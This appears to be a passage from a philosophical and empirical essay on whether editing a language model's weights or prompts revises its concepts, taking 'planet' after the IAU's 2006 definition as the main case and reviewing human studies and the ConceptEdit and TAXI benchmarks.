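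One response, which Block calls molecularism, is that only a small part of the web fixes a word's meaning. "Chase", for example, might mean "try to catch", whatever else people believe about chasing. But someone has to say which part counts, and that division looks like the analytic-synthetic distinction again.

Another response is to treat sameness of belief as a matter of degree. Stich imagines future scientists whose beliefs about hydrogen differ radically from ours, but who agree that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. He asks whether they share our belief about the explosion, and the natural answer seems to be both yes and no.

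An engineer can also stipulate which inferences matter. For the IAU's definition, these would link each of the three conditions to a verdict on whether a body is a planet, in both directions. This does not answer Quine, because the engineer chooses the boundary rather than finding it in the model, but it gives the tester a finite list of inferences to check. The tester can then supply premises without mentioning the definition and see whether the model draws the new conclusions, and whether it has stopped inferring that a body is a planet from its shape and orbit alone.

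### Concepts that depend on the world and on other speakers

Externalists hold that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a place just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is chemically different from water. A person on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could be alike in every relevant internal respect, and each could call the local liquid "water", but they would be talking about different liquids.

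Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that a person's concepts also depend on how other speakers use words. His example is a patient who tells a doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient has a false belief about arthritis. If the patient's community had used the word for a wider range of ailments, he would have had a different belief with the same internal history, and that belief could have been true.

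If this also applies to language models, changing the weights may alter only the conception. The model's word "planet" would get its content from the people whose writing it learned from, and an edit would correct the model much as the doctor corrects the patient. A model that learned that planets are things with green polka dots would have an absurd belief about planets, not a concept of spotted things. The concept could also change while the weights stay the same. A model trained before the 2006 vote might come to use "planet" with its new meaning because its users do, even though it still calls Pluto a planet. It isn't obvious whether such a model belongs to the linguistic community that wrote its training text or to the one that uses it now.

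Sawyer distinguishes a word's meaning from the concept it expresses, and one of Burge's later examples supports the distinction. In it, a man knows exactly how his community defines "sofa" but suspects that everyone is wrong about what sofas are. He understands the word's meaning, and his doubt is about sofas themselves. On Sawyer's view, a revised definition can therefore succeed in two separate ways, by being accepted and by being true. An engineer who edits a model can at best bring about something like acceptance.

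Sawyer writes about people, and it is unclear whether a language model could have a concept in this sense. Having one requires, among other things, relations to the things the concept is about that do not depend on already having other concepts. If a model trained only on text has such relations to planets, it has them through the people who wrote the text.

This is part of a wider dispute over whether a language model's words refer to anything. Skeptics say that a model has learned only which words tend to occur together, so nothing connects its word "Pluto" with Pluto. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen cites Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen for the more favorable view that the training text indirectly grounds a model's words and gives them a limited form of meaning. The way people use names offers some support for this. Almost nobody who talks about Eris has observed it, but they can still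 refer to it because the name goes back to the astronomers who did. However, people usually intend to use a name as others use it, and it is uncertain whether a model has any such intention. Arai and Tsugawa instead treat truth in language models as relative to the training data. They suggest that the models may be evidence against externalism itself, although they say that this needs more empirical work.

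Whichever side is right, a definition recited by an edited model is not evidence of a new concept. If the model's words refer through a community of speakers, an ordinary edit changes its conception but not its concept. If its words do not refer, then by externalist standards it had no such concept to change.

An externalist could still test the model's conception, and could also test whether the model defers to experts. Burge's patient accepts the doctor's correction because he means to use "arthritis" as doctors do. A model that deferred in this way would revise its definition of "planet" after a new IAU resolution, but not because a user insisted. This would still be indirect evidence, because the relations that matter to an externalist lie in the model's history and surroundings, which its answers can't fully show.

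### Concepts as ways of sorting things

In *Classification procedures as the targets of conceptual engineering*, Nado (2021) proposes a target that does not require settling what concepts are. In a passage that Allen quotes, Nado defines a classification procedure as "any procedure that, when followed, allows the user to sort" entities into those in a category and those outside it. Conceptual engineering would then consist of replacing one such procedure with another. Two procedures can give the same results. For example, a memorized list of the eight planets and the IAU's three conditions for being a planet sort the known bodies of the Solar System in the same way. The words "when followed" also matter because a model can store a description of a procedure without using it to sort anything.

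Carnap's 1955 paper explains how one could find out which rule a system follows. It argues, against Quine, that experiments can reveal a word's intension as well as its extension. In Carnap's example, two linguists study a German speaker named Karl. One writes in a dictionary that "Pferd" means horse, and the other that it means horse or unicorn. Since there are no unicorns, Karl's answers about real animals fit both entries. Quine had said that in such cases "we have nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about." But a linguist can describe a horse-like animal with one horn, or show Karl a picture of it, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". If he says no, that supports the first entry.

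Carnap then replaces Karl with a robot. It has one input for objects it can see, a second for written descriptions, and a third for a predicate such as "planet". It can affirm that the predicate applies, deny it or abstain. For a predicate $Q$ and a description $d$, Carnap's account of its answers comes to this:

$$r(Q,d)=\begin{cases}\text{affirm} & \text{if } d \text{ implies } G_1\\ \text{deny} & \text{if } d \text{ implies } G_2\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

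The boundary of the intension lies between $G_1$ and $G_2$. If a model follows the IAU's definition for bodies in the Solar System, $G_1$ is meeting all three requirements and $G_2$ is failing at least one. The model should abstain if a description covers a body's shape and orbit but gives no information about its neighborhood.

Allen describes Carnap's robot as receiving a definition along with the description, but in Carnap's own paper it receives only the predicate. The difference matters greatly for model editing. A system given the definition can show that it can apply a text, but without the definition its answers depend on whatever rule it already has, which is what an edit is supposed to change. An edited model should therefore take Carnap's original test, with the option to abstain. Allen removed that option by telling GPT-4 in the prompts to answer "negative" when it lacked enough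 information.

Carnap requires the descriptions to use only words whose meaning the investigator has already worked out, and never the predicate under test. A description of 2017 OF201 should therefore not call it a "dwarf planet candidate". The investigator should also check beforehand how the model uses "orbit" and "neighborhood", because misunderstanding either word could produce a wrong verdict.

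Even these precautions do not fully answer Quine. Suppose a tester describes a body the size of Mars in a crowded orbit, and the model calls it a planet. The model may be following the old rule, or it may be following the new one and believe that so large a body would soon clear its orbit. The tester can add that the orbit stays crowded and ask again, but interpreting the next answer will depend on further assumptions about what the model believes.

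Carnap thought that studying the robot's blueprint would be more powerful than asking the robot questions. One can measure a car's acceleration by driving it, or calculate it from the structure of the engine. Such a calculation can cover every possible case at once. The weights of a language model are a complete blueprint, but using them to calculate the answer to a single prompt is just running the model. To derive a general condition like $G_1$ from the weights, researchers would need laws that connect weights to whole classes of answers.

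### Concepts as default information

Psychologists usually study concepts as information in memory that people use to recognize and think about things. In the philosopher Edouard Machery's version of this view, a concept is the information that someone retrieves by default when thinking about a kind of thing. For dogs, this might include barking and having four legs, but not the rules of a dog show. This definition reduces the problem of holism, since most new beliefs never become part of the default. Experiments on memory can also study where the default ends, although the boundary may be blurred.

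Van de Poel observes that what psychologists call a concept resembles what others call a conception. The same edit could therefore change a concept in Machery's sense but only a conception in an externalist's sense.

A prototype represents the typical features of a kind, and Rudolph and colleagues treat it as a set of features with different strengths. The color part of an apple prototype might be 70% red, 25% green and 5% yellow. A language model's probabilities for the next word after "Apples are the color" could have the same proportions. People classify typical examples of a category faster and learn sooner that they belong to it, which is some of the evidence that people have prototypes. Rudolph and colleagues leave open whether a concept also includes something else, such as a definition that determines what the concept applies to.

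Rudolph and colleagues use the example of a nurse to show how a prototype can differ from a definition. Someone may accept that men can be nurses and still mistake a male nurse for a doctor. About 85% of nurses in the United States were women in 2017, so a model that associated female pronouns with nurses 95% of the time would have an inaccurate prototype. Rudolph and colleagues think that even an accurate prototype may need changing if it reflects unfair social conditions or leads people to treat individuals unfairly.

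Developers call such changes de-biasing. They can, for example, swap pronouns in the training text or train a model on human ratings that penalize stereotypes. Rudolph and colleagues describe de-biasing as a tool for engineering human concepts, because they expect a model's revised outputs to influence the people who read them. They deny that de-biasing a model is itself conceptual change, though they allow that a model might have concepts "in a thin sense" if storing prototype information is enough. The introduction to the volume edited by Burgess and colleagues defines conceptual engineering more broadly, as improving representational devices of any kind. If a model's outputs count as such devices, revising them could be conceptual engineering even if no person's concept changed.

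A perfect edit in the planet example would change the extension of "planet", but on a prototype account it would hardly change the concept. Pluto was never a typical planet, and the IAU's definition leaves the main features of typical planets, such as Jupiter and Earth, as they were. Successfully de-biasing "nurse" would change the prototype and hardly affect the extension. A tester therefore cannot infer one kind of change by measuring the other.

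A researcher could test default information by having the model continue ordinary sentences, such as "The planets of the Solar System are", without letting it reason first. If the model includes Pluto when it has to answer at once but leaves it out after writing down the three conditions, then the definition can override the default but has not replaced it.

### What each account requires of an edited model

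The accounts would differ on whether that last model has a new concept. It can follow the new classification procedure and may draw all the stipulated inferences, but its default information is still the old kind. An externalist would say that its conception has changed in part. A model that only recites the definition, by contrast, would have a new concept on only one of these accounts, strict holism.

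| Account | What counts as a change of concept | Matching test | A model that only recites the new definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential role | The model makes the new inferences and stops making the old ones | Supply premises without the definition and see what the model concludes | Unchanged, except under strict holism, where any new belief is enough |
| Externalism | The model's words come to stand in different relations to the world or to a community of speakers | Examine its training history and use; its answers can test only conception and deference | Unchanged, with at most one new belief in its conception |
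| Classification procedure | The model follows a different rule when it sorts things | Describe real and hypothetical bodies without using the word "planet", and let the model affirm, deny or abstain | Unchanged, because it can state the rule but does not follow it |
| Default information and prototypes | Different information comes up when the model has no prompt to reason about the definition | Measure its immediate continuations and its associations with typical features | Unchanged, because the old information is still the default |

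## What happens when people are taught a revised concept

Many people who were taught that there are nine planets have since learned the IAU's definition, which excludes Pluto. Pluto may still come to mind when someone mentions planets, but it would be odd to conclude from that alone that they never learned the new concept. Anyone who holds an edited model to a stricter standard than these people needs a reason. Experiments on people show what learning a revised concept usually changes and what it leaves in place.

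### The implementation problem

The implementation problem is whether and how a proposed concept can be brought into use. Cappelen thinks engineers can do very little about it. On his externalist view, a word's meaning depends on the history of its use, experts, complicated patterns of use over time and what the world is like. In a passage that Koch and colleagues quote, he calls these factors "too complex, messy, nonsystematic, amorphous, and unstable" to understand fully, and says that they "are not within our control". If he is right, the IAU could vote on a definition of "planet" but could not give the English word that meaning.

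Koch replies that some versions of externalism are meant to explain how meanings shift. If enough speakers keep using a word as if it already had a new meaning, it will eventually have that meaning. He calls this collective long-range control. Teachers who list eight planets year after year would be exercising it, although no single teacher could change the meaning.

Jorem replies that changing a word's standing meaning is only one way to implement a concept. Speakers can also adjust what a word conveys in a given context, mean something special by it, or in effect speak a slightly different language. The philosopher Mark Pinder describes a soccer pundit who uses "statistician" for a fan who never plays but knows every score and rule. The new use succeeds if the audience understands it, regardless of what the word means in English.

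Both replies depend on the difference between a word's public meaning and what individuals have in mind when they use it. Editing a model is much more like changing what one individual has in mind than changing a public meaning. It is also more direct than teaching, because a developer can alter the weights without persuading anyone. *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, by Queloz and Bieber, points out that professions that need to coordinate new concepts can put an institution in charge of adopting them. But an institution such as the IAU can't directly change an astronomer's memory. A developer can directly change every weight in a model, but still doesn't control every inference the model makes, since no particular weight holds the concept.

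Editing a model's concept doesn't change how people use the word, so a model with the new sense of "planet" and users with the old one may misunderstand each other without noticing. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*, Gibbons describes this as a common risk of giving a familiar word a new sense. Allen suggests that correcting an online knowledge base such as Wikidata to fit a new definition could gradually change what a word means for the people who rely on it. A widely used language model might have a similar influence, but a tester would have to look for this further effect in how users use the word.

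### Teaching people about Pluto

Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, tried to revise people's concepts of a planet and a dinosaur. They recruited 1,091 adults online, most of them in the United Kingdom. In total, 730 read an explanation of either why Pluto is not a planet or why birds are dinosaurs. Some read a text of about 200 words, and others read a longer version with pictures. The other 361 people were a control group and read nothing.

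Between about two hours and three days later, the readers took what looked like an unrelated survey. Landes and Reuter disguised it because people who recognize a test tend to give the answer they think the researcher wants. They posted it from a different account, changed its appearance and hid the question they cared about among four others, on subjects such as Taylor Swift. After leaving out twelve readers who had guessed the purpose, they analyzed the answers of 548.

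Each participant either completed a sentence such as "Pluto is ...", listed three features that came to mind, or picked out the planets or dinosaurs from four items that included Pluto or a seagull. Landes and Reuter counted the answers that conflicted with the experts, such as "a planet" for Pluto or "extinct" for dinosaurs, and compared the readers with the control group.

| Task | Planet: $\chi^2$ ($p$) | Planet: approximate $\phi$ | Dinosaur: $\chi^2$ ($p$) | Dinosaur: approximate $\phi$ |
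|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting items | 33.48 (< 0.001) | 0.47 | 36.61 (< 0.001) | 0.49 |
| Completing a sentence | 8.67 (0.003) | 0.24 | 2.88 (0.089) | 0.14 |
| Listing features | 8.05 (0.005) | 0.23 | 0.77 (0.38) | 0.07 |

The effect size $\phi=\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$ ranges from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1. The values here are estimates that assume equal group sizes, with an $n$ of about 150 per comparison. By this measure, a few minutes of reading had roughly twice as much effect on how people sorted Pluto as on what they said about it unprompted. On the two open-ended tasks, the share of people who called Pluto a planet fell by around 20 percentage points. Landes and Reuter estimate that 60% to 80% of such participants had the old concept as their default, which means that many readers must have kept it.

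Reading about dinosaurs changed how people sorted a seagull but had no clear effect on the other tasks. One possible reason is that the change was less familiar. In a follow-up with 180 people, 49% agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, but only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Participants also rated Pluto as much more similar to a typical planet than an eagle is to a typical dinosaur (a standardized difference of 1.0). This similarity may not explain the result, though, because resembling a typical planet should make Pluto harder to exclude from the category.

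If familiarity matters for models too, a tester should check what the original model had already learned. A model trained on text from after 2006 was trained on many copies of the IAU's definition, and an edit may only need to make that definition more prominent. Success with such a model would be weak evidence of how well the same method installs a concept that is new to a model.

Landes and Reuter consider the objection that they changed only beliefs, and they concede that the sorting task may have tested knowledge of scientific facts. They think the open-ended tasks come closer to measuring concepts in Machery's sense, because these tasks record the information people retrieve by default. Another possibility is that readers ended up with two concepts, an everyday one and a scientific one, much as a tomato is a fruit to a botanist but not to a cook. The dinosaur case is also less relevant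 to new definitions, because paleontologists discovered that birds belong to the group the word "dinosaur" already covered, rather than redefining the word.

The study compared different groups of people, so it cannot show how any one person's concept changed. It also did not separate readers who understood and accepted the explanation from those who did not. Someone who answered "a planet" might have learned the new concept and kept the old one, or might never have learned the new one.

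### Inferences that people know are wrong

In *Conceptual control*, Fischer (2020) asks how far people can make their reasoning follow a new definition. His evidence comes from experiments on how people understand words with several related senses. A word quickly activates a stereotype, a set of features people associate with its most familiar sense. To understand a less familiar sense, people often keep this stereotype and suppress the parts that don't fit.

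Suppression can fail, as Fischer and Paul Engelhardt found with the verb "see". People usually use it for vision, which suggests that the thing seen is in front of the viewer. But "Jack sees the problems he left behind" means that Jack knows about his past problems, and their location in space is irrelevant. Participants in a preliminary study were confident that such spatial inferences are usually wrong. Even so, readers of such sentences took longer over "he left behind" than over "that lie ahead", and their pupils widened, which is a sign of mental effort.

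The spatial inference also affected what readers judged plausible. Given paraphrases without the word "see", people found it more plausible that someone knows about past problems than about future ones. With "see", they found it more plausible that someone sees the problems that lie ahead than the ones behind. Fischer predicts such errors when one sense of a word is far more common than the others and a less common sense shares only some of its central features. He argues that telling people that a word has a special sense does not help, because they need to suppress part of the old stereotype, not find a new one.

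The metaphorical sense of "see" is already part of ordinary English, so these experiments don't directly test what happens after someone learns a new definition. They do show that a person can fully understand one sense of a word and still draw inferences from another. Fischer expects less trouble when a new sense only adds information to the old stereotype. The IAU's definition largely does this, since it leaves the typical features of planets unchanged. A definition that cancelled some central features of planets and kept others would be a harder test of both people and models.

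An old association can also persist without affecting judgment. Fischer reports early evidence that "homophobic" still makes people think briefly of a mental health condition, as "claustrophobic" does, but that this passing thought does not influence their later reasoning. A tester who finds a trace of an old concept in a model should therefore check whether it affects the model's conclusions.

### Old theories under time pressure

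Some concepts that people revise at school go back to early childhood. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested whether learning science removes these early concepts. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as possible, covering ten subjects from fractions to evolution. Half of the statements had the same answer in the scientific theory and the theory that children typically hold. For example, the Moon revolves around the Earth in both theories. The other half had different answers, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun."

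The students were less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects. In astronomy, they got 83% of the consistent statements right and 66% of the conflicting ones. They were also slower on the conflicting statements, averaging 3,765 milliseconds compared with 3,324 for the consistent ones. When Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, the delay was still statistically significant in nine subjects. Dividing the reported $t$ values by $\sqrt{65}$ gives standardized differences in speed of about 0.35 for astronomy and 1.2 for fractions.

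A larger study followed in 2012, with 150 students according to Scientific American. Shtulman concluded that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions", as quoted in Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*.

The errors alone are weak evidence for this conclusion. Students got only 47% of the conflicting statements about evolution right, which suggests that many had never learned the scientific theory. The slower correct answers are better evidence, though some conflicting statements may simply be harder. For example, "Pressure produces heat" seems less familiar than "Ovens produce heat".

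In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2023) dealt with part of this problem by teaching the material themselves. They gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which also corrected common mistakes, and then an eight-question quiz. Eighty-five percent answered every question correctly, and the rest missed one or two. In the subject they had just studied, the accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. But the tutorial did not reduce the extra time they needed for counterintuitive statements. That delay shrank slightly with practice, by the same amount whether or not the student had studied the subject.

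Experts show the same pattern. Shtulman and Young cite an earlier study in which science professors were slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones, and another in which biologists were slower to classify plants than animals as living things. Some of the professors were answering questions outside their field, and a biologist who studies cells may rarely think about whether plants are alive. Still, the biologists clearly have the scientific concept of life.

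People once learned from books that Pluto was a planet, so that belief may be easier to dislodge than an intuition from early childhood. Therefore, although the studies by Shtulman and colleagues show that old concepts can survive in competent people, they don't show how strongly the old concept of a planet survives in people who have learned the new one.

### A fair human baseline

If biologists can have the scientific concept of life while a childhood concept still slows them down, then requiring an edited model to lose every trace of its old concept is too strict. Completely removing the old concept of "planet" would even be a fault, because a model needs it to understand what astronomers wrote in 1930.

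This does not excuse a model that has only memorized the new definition. To tell the cases apart, a tester could compare accuracy on questions whose answers the revision leaves alone with accuracy on questions whose answers it changes:

$$G = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{changed}}$$

$G$ was 0.17 for the students in astronomy, and in Shtulman and Young's study it fell to 0.04 after the tutorial. A model that recites the IAU's conditions but still counts nine planets could score close to 1 on questions like "Is Mars a planet?" and close to 0 on questions like "Is Pluto a planet?", so its $G$ would be close to 1. The tester should report both accuracies alongside $G$, because an edit that damaged the model's answers to all the questions would also make $G$ small.

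The human figures come from other questions, so they are only a rough guide. A fair baseline would come from adults who had learned the same definition from similar material and had shown that they understood it. Some time later, they would answer the same questions as the model without knowing what the test was about. A second group that had not learned the definition would answer them too. The tasks should include sorting unfamiliar bodies such as 2017 OF201, drawing inferences and completing sentences without time to reflect, and each task should be scored separately. Astronomers would be a useful third group because they have used the new concept for years. The TAXI study of edited categories included a human comparison group, but most of this design is still untried.

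A model is easier to test than a person in some ways. The tester can keep an exact copy from before the edit as the control. Masking is also simpler because, if the edit is in the weights, the tester can start a new conversation that does not mention the definition instead of waiting several hours.

People hesitate when two answers compete, but response times can't show this competition in a standard language model, because it runs the same layers for each token however hard the question is. A tester could instead check how much probability the model still gives to the old answer, but nobody has shown that this measures the same thing as a person's delay. Brain imaging studies that Shtulman and Young cite suggest that people actively inhibit their old intuitions, and patients with Alzheimer's disease, who lose some of this ability, return to them. Edited models can also contain suppressed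 facts, but they may suppress them differently.

These experiments also don't set a limit on what an edit could achieve. An engineer might find a way to delete a model's old theory, which teachers cannot do with a student's. The human baseline is a standard for having learned a concept, and some uses will require a stricter one. If a model applies a revised medical definition, for example, patients may reasonably want it to make fewer mistakes than a student who has just passed a quiz.

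## Whether a redefined concept is applied to its instances

The most direct test of a redefined concept is to give a model the new definition and then ask about things the old one covered. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for this, ConceptEdit, from DBpedia, a database that sorts Wikipedia's subjects into categories. The benchmark contains 452 concepts, such as "publisher" and "military person", and 8,767 instances of them. In each edit, they gave one concept the definition of another. For example, they gave "military person" the definition of a jockey, "someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing". A model that adopted this definition would count jockeys, and no longer soldiers, as military persons.

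### Reciting the definition and sorting by it

The usual measures of reliability, generalization and locality would not detect such a change, so Wang and colleagues added two more. The first, instance change, compares the model's answers about an instance before and after the edit. As they report it, the score amounts to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[I_{\theta}(t_i\in C_i)-I_{\theta_e}(t_i\in C_i)\big],$$

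where $t_i$ is an instance of the concept $C_i$, and $I$ is 1 if the model says that the instance belongs to the concept and 0 if it says that it doesn't. An instance that the model accepted before the edit and rejects afterward adds 1 to the sum. One that goes the other way subtracts 1, so the score can be negative.

The second measure, concept consistency, scores the definition that the edited model writes when it generates text freely. GPT-4 compares this text with the new and old definitions and gives it 1 if it is closer to the new one, −1 if closer to the old one and 0 if unclear.

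Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and a prompt that states the new definition. These are their results for edits in which the two concepts came from the same broad category, such as soldiers and jockeys:

| Method | Reliability, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Instance change, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Instance change, Mistral-7B | Instance change, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 19.3% |
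| ROME | 92.5% | 32.7% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| Prompt | 89.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | −18.1% |

On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning scored perfectly on the new definition but barely changed the model's judgments about which instances belong to the concept. ROME scored slightly lower on the definition but changed about a third of those judgments. All the published instance scores are whole multiples of 1/452, so the experiment apparently tested one instance per concept rather than all 8,767 instances. If so, fine-tuning changed a net 3 judgments out of 452, and ROME changed 148.

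Fine-tuning's perfect reliability score doesn't mean the model always writes the new definition, because reliability compares the text with the target one token at a time. In free generation, the program samples each token from the model's probabilities, and one unlikely token can change the rest of the text. When the fine-tuned model wrote freely, 366 of its definitions were closer to the new version and 71 to the old. Some edited definitions blended the two. For example, "beach volleyball player" was supposed to take on the definition of a candidate for an award or position, but the model described someone with the potential to play beach volleyball competitively. Still, there were far more new definitions (366) than new judgments (3).

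The two methods probably gave different results because they make their changes in different places. Fine-tuning trained a single layer to continue the prompt "The definition of publisher is" in a new way. ROME tied its change to the word "publisher", so the change could also take effect when a question about a particular company contained that word. This can't be the whole explanation, because in GPT-J fine-tuning changed more judgments than ROME did.

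The test also has some noise. Each question's prompt starts with two worked examples, and the first labels FrancoAngeli as a publisher. This contradicts the edit when the edit has redefined "publisher". DBpedia's list of military persons also includes an infantry regiment and a civil war. Wang and colleagues tried to use only instances that the original model accepted, and had the model suggest a substitute where it recognized none. GPT-J still rejected some of these instances. It then accepted some of the rejected ones when the new definition was added to the prompt, which made its score for prompting negative.

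### What a complete revision would score

A score of 33% sounds like one-third of a success, but that depends on the edit. Let $E$ be the concept's old extension and $E^*$ its new one. A model that applied the new definition perfectly would have an instance change of

$$\frac{|E\setminus E^*|}{|E|},$$

the share of old members that the new definition excludes. For "planet" under the IAU's final definition, this is one in nine, or 11%. For the IAU's earlier draft, it is zero, because all nine planets would have stayed and others would have joined them.

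| Edit | Should leave | Should stay | Should enter | Correct instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Military person" defined as a jockey | Nearly all soldiers | Soldiers who also race | Jockeys | Close to 100% |
| "Planet" under the IAU's final definition | Pluto | The other eight | No known body | 11% |
| "Planet" under the IAU's draft | None | All nine | Eris, Ceres and others | 0% |

ROME's 33% is therefore far too low for most ConceptEdit edits, but it would be three times the correct figure for the planet edit. Under the draft definition, a model that had learned nothing would get the correct score.

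Instance change also covers only the second column of this table, so it measures whether old members leave the concept but not whether new ones enter. A model that answered "No" to every question about military persons would score 100% without having any concept of a military person left. Some of ROME's changed judgments may have this problem, since disrupting a model's representation of "publisher" could make it reject publishers without making it accept anything else. Locality scores can't rule this out, because the locality prompts in ConceptEdit are requests for the definitions of other concepts. A better test would also include the question of whether a jockey such as Frankie Dettori is a military person. It would report separate accuracy scores for things that should leave the concept, stay in it and enter it, because a model that always answered "No" would score 100% on the first group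 and 0% on the other two.

An edit like this also may not revise a concept at all. On most of the views of topic continuity, defining a soldier as a jockey replaces the concept and keeps only the word, as the polka-dot definition does for "planet". A person who read that "military person" means a jockey would probably suspect a joke or a special use of the phrase and go on calling soldiers military persons. If a model does the same, it may have learned a second sense of the phrase, and the question about the instance does not specify which sense the tester means.

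This limits what we can learn from ConceptEdit about more sensible revisions. A modest redefinition contradicts much less of what the model has learned, so it may be easier to install. But it also has to change a few judgments while leaving similar ones alone, and ConceptEdit does not test this precision. Its comparison of related and unrelated concepts doesn't help much either. Models wrote the new definition more readily when it came from a related concept, but instance change was about the same for both groups (32.7% and 34.5% for ROME on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat). Even the related pairs mostly share no members, whereas the old and new concepts of a planet share eight.

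Researchers still use the benchmark. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) includes it alongside two collections of factual edits. But the three usual measures for judging factual edits, as defined in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), still don't cover the instances of a redefined concept.

### What follows from belonging to a category

ConceptEdit covers inferences that lead to a concept, such as from a person's career to the verdict that they are a military person. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, tested inferences that start from one. Anyone who learns that a Pekingese is a dog can infer that it barks and has four legs. Powell and colleagues made 976 edits that moved something into a new category, such as turning a cobra into a dog, and then checked whether the model also attributed the new category's properties to it, although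 the edits had not mentioned them.

An edit counted as successful if the model chose the new category in a multiple-choice question. Consistency was the proportion of correct answers about properties that should change, and invariance was the proportion of correct answers about properties that the old and new categories share. The editing experiments used Llama-2 7B.

| | Edit success | Consistency | Invariance |
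|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | .03 | .14 | .78 |
| Fine-tuning | .98 | .23 | .73 |
| ROME | .78 | .43 | .76 |
| Prompt | 1.0 | .47 | .91 |
| People | not measured | .86 | .91 |

Fine-tuning almost always installed the new category, but its consistency was .23, no better than guessing (roughly .25). The unedited model scored only .14 because the wrong answers included the thing's original properties, which it tended to choose. The increase may therefore mean only that fine-tuning weakened some old associations. ROME made the edit successfully less often, but its consistency was nearly twice as high. The same pattern appeared in ConceptEdit, where the method that was better at installing the statement was worse at changing what should follow from it.

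The edits worked slightly better for unusual members of a category than for typical ones. With ROME, consistency was .45 for subjects such as the Pekingese and .40 for subjects such as the Labrador, which appear about ten times as often in a large collection of text. If this also holds for concepts, it should be easier to reclassify 2017 OF201 than Pluto.

The human figures come from 1,900 judgments by 19 people in the United States. They were asked to imagine, for instance, that a cobra was a kind of dog, and then to choose the properties it would have. The prompted model received almost the same instruction, so .86 against .47 is a fair comparison of how well people and Llama-2 reason from a supposition. It is not a fair comparison between people and models with edited weights, because an edit is supposed to change what the model treats as true, while the people were only asked to imagine.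 People who had to revise an actual belief might do worse. In the experiments on Pluto, many readers still seemed to default to the old classification within a few days of reading why it had changed.

TAXI also tests edited facts more than edited concepts. Reclassifying a cobra as a dog changes one animal's category but not the rule for being a dog. TAXI's finding that a model can give the right category and fail to reason from it also applies to redefined concepts. However, TAXI's categories suit this kind of test unusually well, because being a dog implies many familiar properties, while being a dwarf planet implies very few. A tester could ask whether Pluto has cleared its orbit, but the edit may have already stated the answer.

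Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, came closer to editing a concept by adding features to ordinary nouns. Their method, REMEDI, does not alter the weights. While the model is reading a word such as "olive", the program replaces the word's activation vector $h_{\text{entity}}$ with

$$z=h_{\text{entity}}+Wh_{\text{attr}}+b,$$

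where $h_{\text{attr}}$ represents the new feature, such as "is made of metal", and a separate training process has found suitable values for $W$ and $b$.

Hernandez and colleagues used a psychological study to see what else should change. In that study, about thirty people listed the features of each of 541 concepts. Things made of metal are often shiny, for example, so a metal olive should be shiny too. In GPT-J, REMEDI raised the probability of such related features by an average of 7.1 percentage points, while stating the new feature in the prompt raised it by 0.4 points. The probability of unrelated features barely changed. The correlation between the model's probabilities for related features and the human data rose from .11 to .29.

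The concept's original features moved in both directions, with an average change of only 0.5 points but a standard deviation of 3.6. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model lost features that conflicted with the new one; an olive made of metal, for example, is not edible. If a concept is default information, this looks more like a change of concept than anything in ConceptEdit, because several features shift together, roughly as people would expect.

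The method's training examples were pairs of features that tend to occur together, and the goal was to make the second more likely after adding the first. The experiment then used other pairs of the same kind. The results show that one general transformation can produce these patterns for new pairs, but it's less clear that adding "metal" would have made "shiny" more likely if the training hadn't encouraged this. The change also lasts only while the program keeps inserting the altered vector, and the experiment did not test how the model classifies particular olives.

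### Definitions supplied in a prompt

In October 2023, Allen put definitions in GPT-4's prompts instead of editing its weights. GPT-4's judgments about which objects are planets mostly agreed with Wikidata, but it often failed to apply the IAU's condition that a planet orbits the Sun.

GPT-4 did sometimes use the condition that a planet must orbit the Sun. It rejected one body that Wikidata lists as a planet partly because the description didn't mention such an orbit. But the first reason it gave was that the body was a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass. It may have brought up the orbit only because the body already seemed wrong for a planet.

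Allen also tested three definitions of "woman". The Oxford English Dictionary defines a woman as an adult female human being. Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms, bases its definition on how people identify themselves. Under the third definition, which Haslanger proposed in 2000, someone is a woman only if others take her to have bodily features associated with a female role in reproduction and this contributes to her subordination in society.

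These definitions have very different requirements, but they produced nearly identical verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with Wikidata on 96 people out of 100 using the dictionary, 97 using Haslanger's definition and 98 using Homosaurus. Allen treats this as good performance, but the result for Haslanger's definition is suspicious. Wikidata records a person's sex or gender, not their subordination, and the short Wikipedia biographies that GPT-4 read would rarely mention subordination. Although GPT-4 had instructions to answer "negative" when it lacked information, it accepted 48 of the 50 women in the sample, most likely because it already classified them as women in the ordinary sense.

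One of the two people GPT-4 rejected was Waltraud Klasnic, a former governor of the Austrian state of Styria. Its stated reason was that the description did not show whether she had the relevant bodily features or suffered systematic subordination. Allen counts this as a mistake and points out that GPT-4 misread part of the definition. But the rejection follows the instructions better than the 48 acceptances do.

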